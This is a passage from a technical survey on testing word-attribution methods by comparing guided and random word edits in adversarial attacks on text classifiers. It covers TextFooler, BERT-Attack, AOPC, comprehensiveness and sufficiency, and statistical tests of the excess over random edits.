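| Words edited | 16.7% | 22.0% | 18.5% |
| Accuracy before editing | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy after guided edits | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy after random edits | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Loss from random edits (points) | 17.7 | 13.4 | 30.2 |
| Excess loss from guided edits (points) | 56.8 | 68.3 | 55.2 |

Most of the damage came from the choice of which words to edit. Random edits did 24% as much damage as guided edits on movie reviews, 16% as much on AG News and 35% as much on SNLI. With 1,000 texts per dataset, gaps of 55 points or more are far too large to be due to chance.

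Only the choice of words was random. TextFooler still searched for the most damaging synonym of each word, so the damage from random edits includes the effect of that search as well as the harm done by clumsy rewording. On SNLI, some of the changed predictions may be correct. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid with red hat is running", which entails "a kid is running". If "girl" replaces "kid" in the second sentence, the entailment no longer holds, so a classifier is right to change its answer.

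The paper does not make clear whether the random arm skipped stop words or how many words it edited in each text. The paper's prose puts the stop-word filter in the ranking step, which this test removed, but the line numbers in its algorithm put the filter in the replacement step, which the test kept. If the random arm had no filter, some of its edits went to stop words, and the excess is larger than it would be if both arms edited only content words. For the number of edits, the paper reports only the average share of words edited. The guided attack needs few edits for some texts and many for others, so editing the average share of words in every text would match the two arms overall but not text by text.

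### When the number of edits varies

BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest replacement words. Li and colleagues ran it on MNLI, a dataset of the same kind as SNLI but more varied, replacing words in three different orders. The classifier's accuracy on MNLI was 85.1% before the attack.

| Order of editing | Accuracy after attack | Words edited |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
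| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Lowest-scored first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

The three orders rank as expected, but the excess over random is only 12.3 points, compared with 55 or more for TextFooler. Much of the difference may come from the number of edits. BERT-Attack continues until the label changes or it runs out of words to try, so it can still succeed with a poor order by editing more words. It edited 39% more words with the random order than with the guided order, and 70% more with the reversed order. Even the reversed order reduced accuracy to below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. With the same number of edits for each order, the gap would probably be larger, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

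The guided row may also combine results from two experiments. Each MNLI example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the attack edits one of them. The row's accuracy and edit share match the paper's main results for attacks on hypotheses, but its similarity score, 0.68, matches the results for attacks on premises. If the random and reversed rows come from attacks on premises, they should be compared with a guided accuracy of 11.9%, and the excess is 8.3 points.

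Dirkson and colleagues adapted TextFooler to their name-finding models and tested it both with its word ranking and with randomly chosen words. The ranked attack made the model mislabel 37.3% of the names it had originally found, compared with 9.5% for the random attack. Across three training runs, the random figure varied by ±4.3 points and the ranked figure by ±0.5. The model partly mislabeled a further 52.8% of names under the ranked attack and 20.1% under the random one.

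The random arm also edited fewer words, 6.9% compared with 13.8%. This may be because the average covers only successful attacks, and random edits succeed mainly on names that almost any edit would disrupt. Dirkson and colleagues take the difference to mean that attacks without the ranking need fewer changes to succeed, which is less likely because it would be strange for random selection to have that advantage.

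Suppose that out of 100 texts, 10 change label after one edit to any word, 30 change only after three edits in the guided order, and 60 never change. The guided arm succeeds on 40 texts with an average of 2.5 edits, and the random arm succeeds on 10 with an average of one. The random arm's average is lower only because it fails on the 30 texts that need three edits. On the 10 texts where both arms succeed, they need the same number of edits.

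Fixed budgets avoid this problem. In the same example, both arms have changed ten labels after one edit. After three edits, the guided arm has changed 40 and the random arm still only ten. If the only results available are from attacks that stopped on their own, comparing edit counts on the texts where both arms succeeded is fairer than comparing the two averages, but it leaves out the texts where the ranking helped most.

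The edit budget can be a fixed number of words or a fixed share of the text. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) deleted fixed numbers of words, excluding stop words. From the smallest number of random deletions to the largest, the accuracy of FastText, a simple classifier, fell from 85.3% to 76.4% on the single-sentence reviews in SST2, but only from 86.6% to 86.3% on the much longer IMDB reviews. A fixed number of random edits can therefore have almost no effect on long texts, and subtracting the random drop then leaves nearly the whole guided drop. With a fixed share, the average random drop in an additive model is the same fraction of the total evidence at every text length, so a share is better for pooling short and long texts. A fixed number is easier to interpret when testing whether the attribution found the one or two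 words that matter most.

### Repeats from 2025 and 2026

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the name-finding study all tested versions of BERT, which is tiny by current standards. More recent experiments have found both large and small gaps, but they also use fairly small classifiers or different measures.

The closest repeat with fixed edit budgets is by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who made spelling errors and other small changes in one to ten words of Polish texts. They ranked the words with six attribution methods and compared these rankings with random selection on three transformer classifiers. Selecting words with SHAP changed the most labels at every budget. Plain gradients, and a variant that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did about as well as random selection. On a Polish version of the RoBERTa classifier, typing errors in ten words changed 24.9% of the correct labels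 when the words were selected with SHAP and 13.5% when they were selected with plain gradients. If random selection did about as well as plain gradients here too, typing errors in ten random words would account for roughly half of SHAP's success.

The same study used SHAP rankings from the small classifier to edit texts for larger language models. Typing errors changed 34.8% of Mistral 7B's correct answers on a cyberbullying detection test. For these models, the study compares success with a fixed 5% threshold instead of a random curve, so the result is evidence that Mistral is sensitive to typing errors, but not that the choice of words mattered.

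In *PivotAttack* (2026), which first selects a set of "pivot" words to target, choosing that set at random lowered the success rate only slightly, from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews (1.4% of words edited in both cases) and from 50.6% to 46.0% on short movie reviews (5.1% and 5.2% edited). The classifier was an LSTM, an older design than BERT, so the small drop can't be a sign that newer classifiers are less sensitive to which words change. The attack was also limited to 100 queries. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which attacked a detector of machine-generated text, choosing tokens at random lowered the success rate by 20.81 points.

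Tuck and Verma masked 20 words in each text, one at a time, and measured how far the model's internal representation of the text moved rather than how much accuracy fell. The representation moved 1.93 times as far for adversarial texts as for ordinary ones when the words were chosen by gradient, and 1.88 times as far when they were chosen at random. Adversarial texts were therefore less stable almost regardless of which words were masked, which the gradient results alone could not have shown.

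The ranking seemed to matter much more for a detector trained on these measurements. For one model on AG News, detection scores were between 0.717 and 0.781 with random words and between 0.845 and 0.895 with gradient-chosen words. But the detector also received the importance scores as input, and in the random arm every selected word had a score of 1. The gap in detection can't be credited to word choice alone, because the random arm also lost the information in the scores.

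## Replacement words, stopping rules and query counts

If an attack stops only when the label changes or no words are left, as BERT-Attack does, a random order can eventually reach every word a guided order would. Random and guided selection can then have almost the same success rate even if the guided ranking is very good.

In the additive version of "the plot is dull and lifeless", "dull" adds 2.0 to the negative score, "lifeless" adds 1.5 and "plot" adds 0.3. Suppose that replacing a word removes what it adds, and that the label changes once the score has fallen by 1.9, half of its total. Replacing "dull" is then both sufficient and necessary, because the other five words add only 1.8 in total. The correct ranking changes the label with its first edit. A random order takes 3.5 edits on average, but it always replaces "dull" by the sixth, so both arms succeed every time. With a limit of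 one edit, the random order would succeed one time in six, and with a limit of three, it would succeed half the time.

Real attacks choose each replacement based on the earlier ones, so replacing words in a different order can produce a different text. Most also require the edited text to stay similar to the original, so they can run out of permitted edits before they have replaced every word. How much the order affects the final result therefore depends on which edits the attack permits.

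### One attack in three search spaces

The search space is the set of edited versions of a text that the edit rule and its constraints allow. Without constraints, a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible replacements for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ edited versions, so a six-word sentence with two synonyms per word has 728. A larger space makes a successful edit easier to find, whatever the search order. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers often introduced a new search method together with a new search space, which makes it impossible to tell which of the two raised the success rate. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) makes the same criticism and adds that earlier studies tested their methods in only one space.

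Yoo and colleagues kept the search space fixed and changed only the search method. Their simplest attacks go down a ranking of the words much as TextFooler does, but always choose the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label. No word changes twice, and stop words never change. One of the rankings is a form of leave-one-out that swaps each word for an unknown-word placeholder instead of deleting it. The control shuffles the words and does everything else the same way. (In the paper's pseudocode, the attack gives up at the first word without a replacement, but a random order could hardly have reached the success rates below under that rule.)

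The replacement words came from GloVe word embeddings, adjusted so that synonyms lie close together, and from HowNet and WordNet, two databases of word meanings. A replacement from the embeddings needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word. Replacements from all three sources had to have the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole edited text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original text. These are the success rates against BERT, in percent.

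| Texts and order | GloVe | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, leave-one-out | 33.2 | 92.3 | 55.3 |
| Yelp, random | 29.9 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Movie reviews, leave-one-out | 17.8 | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| Movie reviews, random | 17.6 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| SNLI, leave-one-out | 19.3 | 85.1 | 47.3 |
| SNLI, random | 18.3 | 82.6 | 46.2 |

Eight of the nine gaps are below 5 points. The smallest, on movie reviews with GloVe synonyms, is a difference of one review out of 500. The ninth gap, on Yelp with HowNet, is 20 points. HowNet also produced the largest gaps for an LSTM, including 13 points on movie reviews.

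The limit on whole-text similarity is a likely reason. HowNet replacements don't have to pass the word-similarity test that GloVe replacements do, so the attack has more edits to choose from, and each edit uses up some of the change the limit permits. An attack that edits words in random order can reach the limit by replacing words that matter little, and then be unable to replace an important one.

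A third ranking, PWWS, fits this explanation. It multiplies a word's leave-one-out importance by the damage that the word's best replacement would do. On movie reviews with HowNet, it raised the success rate to 73.6%, 20 points above plain leave-one-out. Such a large difference would be surprising if the attack always tried every word. The result is also a reason for caution about using attack success to judge explanations. A classifier may rely heavily on a word that has no damaging synonym, and a faithful attribution should rank that word high even though ranking it low helps the attack.

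Gradient order did much worse than random order in one case, SNLI with HowNet, where its success rate was 68.4% against 82.6% for random order. Yoo and colleagues don't explain this result. In the same search space, gradient order beat random order by 5.3 points on Yelp and 7.8 on movie reviews, so the SNLI result is weak evidence that gradients are generally worse than chance at picking words.

The order made a clearer difference to the number of edits, which Yoo and colleagues compared only on texts where every search method had succeeded. On Yelp with GloVe synonyms, leave-one-out changed 6.5% of the words and random order changed 8.2%. With HowNet, the figures were 4.7% and 7.5%, so random order needed 58% more edits.

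### Random order and random replacement

A random arm can search for the most damaging replacement, as the guided arm does, or it can draw the replacement at random too. Roth and colleagues list both versions as existing baselines. *Don't Search for a Search Method* tests the fully random baseline described earlier and also a random word order with the best replacements. Together, these tests help show how much of the gap between the guided and fully random arms comes from word order and how much from the choice of replacement.

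The study attacked BERT on movie reviews and SNLI under three sets of constraints. The first used the GloVe space of Yoo and colleagues, with thresholds of 0.9. The second lowered the thresholds to 0.7, and the third removed all constraints, so any of a word's 50 nearest neighbors could replace it. These are the success rates on movie reviews, in percent.

| Order and replacement | Tight | Looser | None |
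|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out order, best replacement | 17.8 | 78.2 | 99.6 |
| Random order, best replacement | 16.8 | 76.7 | 99.6 |
| Random order, random replacement | 11.5 | 33.6 | 68.3 |

In the looser setting, the guided attack beat the fully random one by 44.6 points, of which 1.5 came from the ranking of the words and 43.1 from the choice of replacements. Using the fully random attack as the baseline for testing a ranking would therefore overstate the ranking's contribution by a factor of nearly 30.

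Even the fully random arm uses the classifier's output. It draws one replacement for each word, queries the classifier, and undoes the edit if it raised the score of the correct label. A version that goes through the text repeatedly, drawing new replacements until the label changes or it reaches a limit, had a success rate of 98.7% without constraints. It changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 16.6% for leave-one-out order and 20.2% for random order with the best replacements. The same method did less well on longer texts. *BufferSearch* (2023) tested it on IMDB reviews, and BERT's accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 62.8%.

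Without constraints, replacing words with their farthest neighbors succeeded on 78.3% of movie reviews, compared with 68.3% for random neighbors and 55.5% for the closest ones. These ways of choosing a replacement don't depend on which words matter most to the classifier.

The study does not test guided order with random replacements, so it does not show whether the order would matter more if the replacements were weaker. It might, because a search through 50 candidates can often find a damaging substitute even for a word that contributes little to the prediction.

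### Floors and ceilings

The near-ties in the tight and unconstrained settings have opposite causes. Under tight constraints, most words cannot change at all. *Don't Search for a Search Method* counted the neighbors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for each of the 65,713 words in the embedding vocabulary, and found an average of 0.72. Among words with at least one such neighbor, the average was 2.63, which means that about 73% of the vocabulary had none. The part-of-speech and whole-text constraints reduce the choice further. (The average gives rare and common words equal weight, so the figure for words in actual reviews may differ.)

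If the word that matters has no permitted replacement, both orders fail. Search methods that use more queries give a rough idea of how much this limits the gain from a better ranking. On movie reviews with GloVe synonyms, the best methods that Yoo and colleagues tried, some of which used more than 100 times as many queries as random order, succeeded on 21.8% of texts. Random order succeeded on 17.6%, so even a perfect ranking could probably have gained only about 4 points. On Yelp, the best method succeeded on 47.2% of texts, 17 points more than random order, while leave-one-out beat random order by only 3.3 points.

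With no constraints, nearly every text has some sequence of replacements that changes its label, and replacing words in either order usually produces one. The success rate is 99.6% in both arms, so a better ranking has almost no room to improve it (a ceiling effect).

In the looser setting, the two orders succeeded on 78.2% and 76.7% of the reviews. The stopping rule is the better explanation for this small gap, since both orders eventually try the same words. Neither effect explains it, because both rates had plenty of room to be higher or lower. Experimenters who find a small gap therefore can't attribute it to the search space just because that space is very tight or very loose, and choosing one of intermediate size won't necessarily produce a larger gap.

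Newer classifiers show a similar pattern. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, compared 12 ways of selecting the next word to replace, using WordNet synonyms throughout and no limit on the number of edits. Against a classifier based on Llama 3, all 12 succeeded on 66% to 69% of AG News articles, while the average number of queries ranged from 151 to 259. Success rates varied more in some other tests, most of all on IMDB with GPT-2, where they ranged from 69% to 99%. All 12 methods use feedback from the classifier to find influential words, so the benchmark can't show whether a random order would have done as well.

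### What the ranking costs

Each request for the classifier's output is a query. Leave-one-out uses one query per word to rank the words before the first edit, which is six queries for the invented sentence. A random order uses none. If each word has $T$ possible replacements and the attack tries all of them, the guided arm uses $6 + T$ queries to replace "dull", and the random arm uses $3.5T$ on average. With one replacement per word, the guided arm uses 7 queries and the random arm averages 3.5. With ten, the guided arm uses 16 and the random arm averages 35.

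The experiments show the same reversal. On Yelp with GloVe synonyms, the successful attacks by Yoo and colleagues averaged 187 queries in leave-one-out order and 61 in random order. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, the tight setting on movie reviews took 30.1 queries with leave-one-out order and 12.5 with random order. Without constraints, each word had far more candidates to try, and random order took 172.8 queries while leave-one-out took 153.8.

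Yoo and colleagues also compared success rates at different query budgets. With very few queries, gradient order and random order did better than leave-one-out, which was still using its queries to rank the words. At all but the smallest budgets, leave-one-out did better than random order. Gradient ranking avoids most of these ranking queries but requires access to the model's internals.

A low success rate under a small query limit can therefore reflect the queries used to rank the words. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran TextFooler against BERT on movie reviews averaging 20 words. It succeeded on 13.7% of them with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. Attacks that started from random substitutions succeeded on 90.7% with 50 queries. However, they changed 14% to 31% of the words, compared with 11.4% in TextFooler's few successes, and the constraints on replacements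 also differed. The comparison is useful for planning an attack with few queries, but these differences mean it doesn't isolate the value of ranking the words.

*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, sets a maximum number of queries because unequal counts favor attacks that do more computation. This rule is sensible for comparing attacks but poor for testing explanations. With the 15,000 copies per text that Ribeiro and colleagues used, LIME would exceed a 1,000-query limit before the first edit, however faithful the explanation. Attacks can use a version of LIME that needs fewer queries. *LimeAttack* (2023) does this with a budget of 1,000 queries, and replacing its LIME ranking with a random one lowered the success rate by 9% on movie reviews and 6% on SST-2.

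Even under a shared query limit, experimenters have to decide what to do with the queries that a random arm saves. *PivotAttack*, for example, reserves some of its queries for finding the words to target, and a random arm doesn't need these. If the random arm can use them to try more replacements, the comparison measures how much the ranking helps after accounting for the queries it uses; otherwise, the comparison is closer to a test of the ranking itself.

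### Why a cap brings the gap back

Ghosh and Rusert (2024) give the clearest evidence on the stopping rule in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, where they ran the same attack with and without a cap on edits. They compared leave-one-out with an approximation that needs fewer queries. It removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal does more damage, and repeats until one word is left. In a separate check on 1,000 IMDB reviews, the word leave-one-out ranked highest was missing from the approximation's top ten in 583 reviews and from ten random words in 921. The approximation therefore reproduces the full ranking fairly poorly, though much better than chance.

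Against DistilBERT on IMDB, with a cap of 15 words, leave-one-out lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 37.2% and the approximation lowered it to 58.2%, a gap of 21 points. Without the cap, the accuracies were 3.4% and 3.8%, so the same difference in ranking quality changed accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The gap was also larger when the cap was tighter relative to the length of the text. Fifteen words make up 7% of an average IMDB review, 10% of a Yelp review and 35% of an AG News article. Against DistilBERT, the gaps were 21.0, 15.5 and 2.1 points, respectively. Some of this trend may come from the approximation, which agrees with leave-one-out more often on short texts. Removing the cap doesn't always eliminate the gap. When Ghosh and Rusert edited single characters instead of words, the gap shrank from 9.3 points with a cap of 15 characters to 5.0 with no cap.

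A cap probably also explains much, but perhaps not all, of the TextFooler result, in which guided edits did at least 55 points more damage than random edits to the same share of words. In the looser setting of *Don't Search for a Search Method*, which has the same word-similarity threshold as TextFooler, successful attacks changed 19.8% of the words in leave-one-out order and 22.9% in random order, or 4.0 and 4.6 words in a 20-word review. A cap should produce a gap even between orders this similar, but the 57-point gap on movie reviews seems too large for a cap alone to explain. The rest may depend on two details of TextFooler's random arm that, as noted earlier, are uncertain: whether it skipped stop words and whether it edited the same share of every text.

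### What to hold equal

What the two arms should have in common depends on the question.

| Question | Hold equal | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ranking find words that the classifier relies on? | Pool of words, edit rule, and number of edits in each text | Damage at each number of edits |
| Does the ranking save an attacker edits? | Search space and stopping rule | Success rates, and edits on texts where both arms succeed |
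| Is the ranking worth its cost? | Search space and total queries, including those for the ranking | Success at each number of queries |
| Does the choice of replacement matter? | Words edited and their order | Damage under each replacement rule |

A test of an explanation belongs in the first row. An attack that runs until the label changes can still provide part of the answer if experimenters record the edit at which each label changed. The first five edits are the same whether or not the attack has to stop there, so the share of labels changed by the fifth edit is the success rate with a cap of five. One run in each arm therefore gives the whole curve of success rate against the cap. Comparing falls in the class score requires both arms to continue to the full budget on every text, because an attack that stops when the label changes doesn't show what further edits would have done.

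## Scoring the damage and testing the difference

The measured gap between guided and random edits depends partly on the scoring metric. In the TextFooler test on movie reviews, guided edits lowered accuracy by 56.8 points more than random edits did. Attack success rate usually excludes texts that the classifier got wrong before editing, which were 14% of the total here. Guided edits succeeded on 86.6% of the remaining texts and random edits on 20.6%, a gap of 66.0 points.

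Accuracy can also understate the damage if the arms edit texts that the classifier had misclassified, because some edits will correct a wrong prediction by accident and offset losses elsewhere. Counting how many predictions change from the classifier's original ones avoids this problem.

Both measures register only changes of label. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives the example of a positive review excerpt, "The beautiful images and solemn words". Masking the three highest-ranked words lowers the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%, and masking two more raises it to 94.8%. The label never changes. The probability drops by 27.4 points with three words masked but only 4.3 with five, which is a good reason to average over several budgets.

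### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Sufficiency is the counterpart of comprehensiveness: the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the top $k$ tokens remain. With $N$ for the set of all tokens in the text,

$$\text{Comp}(k) = D(T_k), \qquad \text{Suff}(k) = D(N \setminus T_k).$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For sufficiency, the random baseline keeps $k$ random tokens, and the excess is the random score minus the guided score.

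The two measures have different blind spots, which the invented sentences from earlier make easy to see. In one, either "dull" or "lifeless" is enough for a negative score of 3.0 and "plot" adds 0.3. In the other, "the plot is not bad overall", the score of 3.0 requires both "not" and "bad". Suppose the attribution ranks "dull" first in one and "not" first in the other, and the budget is one word. (The figures are raw scores, not probabilities.)

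| Top word | Comprehensiveness | Random | Sufficiency | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.25 |
| "not" | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Removing "dull" has little effect when the classifier can still use "lifeless", so comprehensiveness misses that "dull" matters. Sufficiency misses the importance of "not" because the word has no effect without "bad". It therefore makes sense to report both measures, even though Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

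Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also have versions based on labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces the fall in probability with a 1 or a 0. Comprehensiveness becomes the share of cases in which deleting the top tokens changes the label, and sufficiency the share in which the top tokens alone preserve it, so high values are good for both. Some explanations consist of phrases, so the number of deleted tokens varies from text to text. The random arm matches the average number over the whole dataset, so the two arms may edit different amounts of any given text, a weakness shared with TextFooler's random arm.

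To average over budgets, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. The general form is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the damage over $L$ steps of deletion:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} D(T_k)$$

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) deletes tokens until none are left, so $L = n$. It computes sufficiency with the same formula but deletes the lowest-ranked tokens first, so the tokens left at each step are the highest-ranked ones. Saifullah and colleagues count the unedited text as a step and divide by $L + 1$ instead of $L$, which lowers every score by a seventh for a six-word sentence and by almost nothing over 200 steps.

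### Guided, reversed and random curves

Saifullah and colleagues compute three deletion curves for each document in DocXEval. They delete words and image patches from highest score to lowest, from lowest to highest, and in random order, averaging the random curve over three shuffles. Each step deletes a fixed percentage, with at most 200 steps, so that curves for long and short documents line up. Their summary score is the AOPC for highest-first deletion minus the AOPC for random deletion, with deletion continuing to the end. This is the area between the two curves, or equivalently the extra degradation from guided deletion, averaged over all deletion levels.

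They also report the area between the descending and ascending curves, which doesn't require a random baseline. This area ranked the explanation methods in much the same way. In an additive model the two areas are interchangeable because the random curve's AOPC lies exactly halfway between the other two, but this doesn't hold when tokens interact. The table gives the AOPC of each order for the invented sentences, with $L = 6$.

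| Sentence and ranking | Descending | Random | Ascending | Descending minus random | Descending minus ascending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, correct weights | 3.45 | 2.22 | 0.98 | 1.23 | 2.47 |
| "dull" or "lifeless", Shapley | 2.70 | 1.34 | 0.65 | 1.36 | 2.05 |
| "not bad", Shapley | 3.00 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| "dull" or "lifeless", leave-one-out | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.55 | −0.04 | −0.25 |

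The two Shapley rankings have almost the same area between their descending and ascending curves, 2.05 and 2.00, yet one beats random deletion by twice as much as the other. Random deletion already does a lot of damage to "not bad" because deleting either word is enough. Measuring how far a ranking beats chance therefore requires the random curve.

An area can also hide the fact that two curves cross. The leave-one-out ranking in the last row loses to random deletion by 0.04 overall, although it is well ahead after one deletion. A reader who cares about the single most important word would draw the wrong conclusion from the area alone. Reporting the curves along with the area solves this, provided the experimenter chooses the range of budgets before seeing the results. Otherwise, the experimenter can easily stop the curve where the guided arm looks best.

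The choice of range matters more for long texts. Once the few words that influence a classifier are gone, the total drop stays about the same at every further step. Averaging over all of a 300-word review can therefore make a good ranking look only slightly better than an ordinary one. Stopping at 50%, as Tropeano and colleagues do, puts more weight on the top of the ranking.

### Comparing scores across classifiers

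One classifier can score higher than another without having more faithful explanations. Crothers and colleagues tested this on eight classifiers, a BERT and a RoBERTa model for each of four datasets, using 200 texts per classifier. They ranked each text's tokens with integrated gradients, then masked them in that order with a placeholder for unknown words until the classifier's label changed. Their score, fidelity, is one minus the average share of tokens masked when the label changed. A text whose label never changes counts as fully masked.

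On Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not, the two models classified almost equally well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal classes) of 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa, but their fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. Most of the difference comes from texts whose label never changed, which made up 9% of texts for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are not toxic, and masking words in a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. It is therefore reasonable for a classifier to keep labeling such a comment as harmless, but doing so lowers its fidelity score.

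The comparison reverses when texts whose labels never changed are left out. RoBERTa's 11.8% must come entirely from the 14% of texts where the label did change, which means those labels changed after about 16% of the tokens were masked, on average. The same calculation gives about 67% for BERT. These two averages cover very different sets of texts, so they don't show that RoBERTa's explanations are better. The reversal shows that a single fidelity score combines how often the label can change at all with how quickly the ranking changes it.

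Scores based on probabilities have the same kind of problem. Tropeano and colleagues removed attention layers from language models to make them more efficient, and measured LIME explanations before and after. Removing one layer from Llama-3 8B left its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, at 0.82, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, comprehensiveness was 0.342.

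They suggest that falling confidence may explain part of the general decline in their results, which is plausible because the probability can't fall by more than its starting value. In this case, LIME's ranking may have got worse, or the altered model may have reacted less to any deletion. The rise in sufficiency from 0.127 to 0.349 points to the ranking, because a model that reacted less to every deletion should also have lost less probability when only the top words remained. Deleting randomly chosen words for comparison would have tested this directly.

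Edin and colleagues trace the problem to the range of scores a classifier allows. They use four toy models with four binary inputs, all set to 1, and an output of 1.0. Two are linear. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Exactly correct attributions get a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on the first and 0.90 on the second, because the second relies mainly on one input. The other two models group the inputs into two pairs, one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. In the OR model, either input in a pair is enough to add the pair's value to the output, while the AND model requires both.

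Their remedy is to rescale each text's AOPC by the lowest and highest values that any deletion order could produce:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The best possible order then scores 1 on every classifier. We can also work out where a random order falls for the toy models, which helps determine what a random arm can and can't replace.

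| Toy model | Lowest AOPC | Random | Highest AOPC | Highest minus random | Random after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread out | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Linear, concentrated | 0.350 | 0.625 | 0.900 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.600 | 0.183 | 0.33 |
| AND | 0.650 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.092 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the random average doesn't make scores comparable between classifiers, since a perfect ranking has an excess of 0.275 on one model and 0.092 on another. Normalization alone doesn't show whether a ranking beats chance. For example, a normalized score of 0.6 is better than random on the OR model and worse than random on the AND model. Dividing the excess by the largest possible excess would solve both problems, because chance would score 0 and the best order 1 on every model. It would still fail on a text whose evidence is spread evenly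 over all the words, because every order does equally well and the denominator is zero.

The differences are just as large in real models. Edin and colleagues tested 12 classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using eight attribution methods and five datasets. On 339 Yelp reviews short enough to try every deletion order, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

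Normalization changed the ranking of classifiers much more than the ranking of attribution methods. For comprehensiveness on AG News, the Kendall correlation between the rankings before and after normalization (1 means the same order) was 0.25 for classifiers and 0.90 for attribution methods. Normalization can't reorder the methods on a single text, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. The small changes in their ranking must come from averaging across texts, since normalization gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Experimenters who compare several explanations of one classifier can usually skip normalization.

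Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. There are $n!$ ways to order $n$ tokens, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use beam search, which extends only the $B$ most promising orders at each step and needs about $Bn^2$ calls to the classifier. With $B = 5$, a 100-token text took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor and a 512-token text about ten minutes. On AG News, stable limits required $B = 1000$. Scoring a random order takes only $n$ calls.

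### A testing procedure

The unit of analysis is the text. Each text gets a guided result and a random result, and the test is whether the difference between them is reliably above zero.

1. Build the two arms as described earlier, with $R$ random subsets per text, and choose the score before seeing any results.
2. For each text, subtract the average damage of the random subsets from the guided damage to get the text's excess, then average the excess over all texts.
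3. Resample the texts with replacement, as many texts as in the original sample, and recompute the average excess. Repeat this 10,000 times or so. The middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval.

Step 3, the bootstrap, has to resample each text's guided and random results together, since resampling them separately would lose the pairing. It also has to resample independent units. In DocXEval's entity recognition tasks, every labeled word is a separate prediction with its own explanation, so each of the 50 forms in the FUNSD dataset produces about 179 results. Results from one form share most of their text, so the bootstrap should resample whole forms.

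A $t$-test on the excess values is a quicker alternative. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) uses one for a model that predicts grocery sales, with the same design except that it deletes days and promotions instead of words. Over 30 randomly chosen products and stores, the average gap between guided and random deletion curves was 0.217, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The standard error is $0.24/\sqrt{30} = 0.044$, so $t = 4.95$ and $p$ is about 0.00003. The ranking may still have failed to beat chance on some series. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, about 18% would be negative.

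Kechyn also repeated the whole evaluation with five random seeds for the attribution method, and the average gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263. This checks variation that neither the $t$-test nor the bootstrap covers, and it is worth doing for LIME and Kernel SHAP because their rankings differ slightly between runs.

**How many random draws.** Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true excess from text to text and $\nu^2$ the average variance from one random draw to the next within a text. Over $n$ texts, the average excess has a variance of

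$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{R}\right).$$

If $\tau^2$ and $\nu^2$ are equal, three draws per text make the variance a third larger than with unlimited draws, and ten draws make it a tenth larger. Beyond ten draws, extra computing time is better used on more texts. DocXEval's three shuffles are therefore reasonable for its datasets of 1,000 documents but rather few for the 50 forms in FUNSD.

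A single text needs more random draws. In the additive sentence, the damage from a random pair has a standard deviation of 1.02. The estimated random mean therefore has a standard error of 0.59 with three draws, which is large relative to the true excess of 2.23, but only 0.10 with 100 draws.

### Permutation tests and short texts

A permutation test asks how often a random choice of words would do at least as much damage as the guided choice. For one text, with random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_R$,

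$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : D(S_r) \ge D(T_k)\}}{R + 1}.$$

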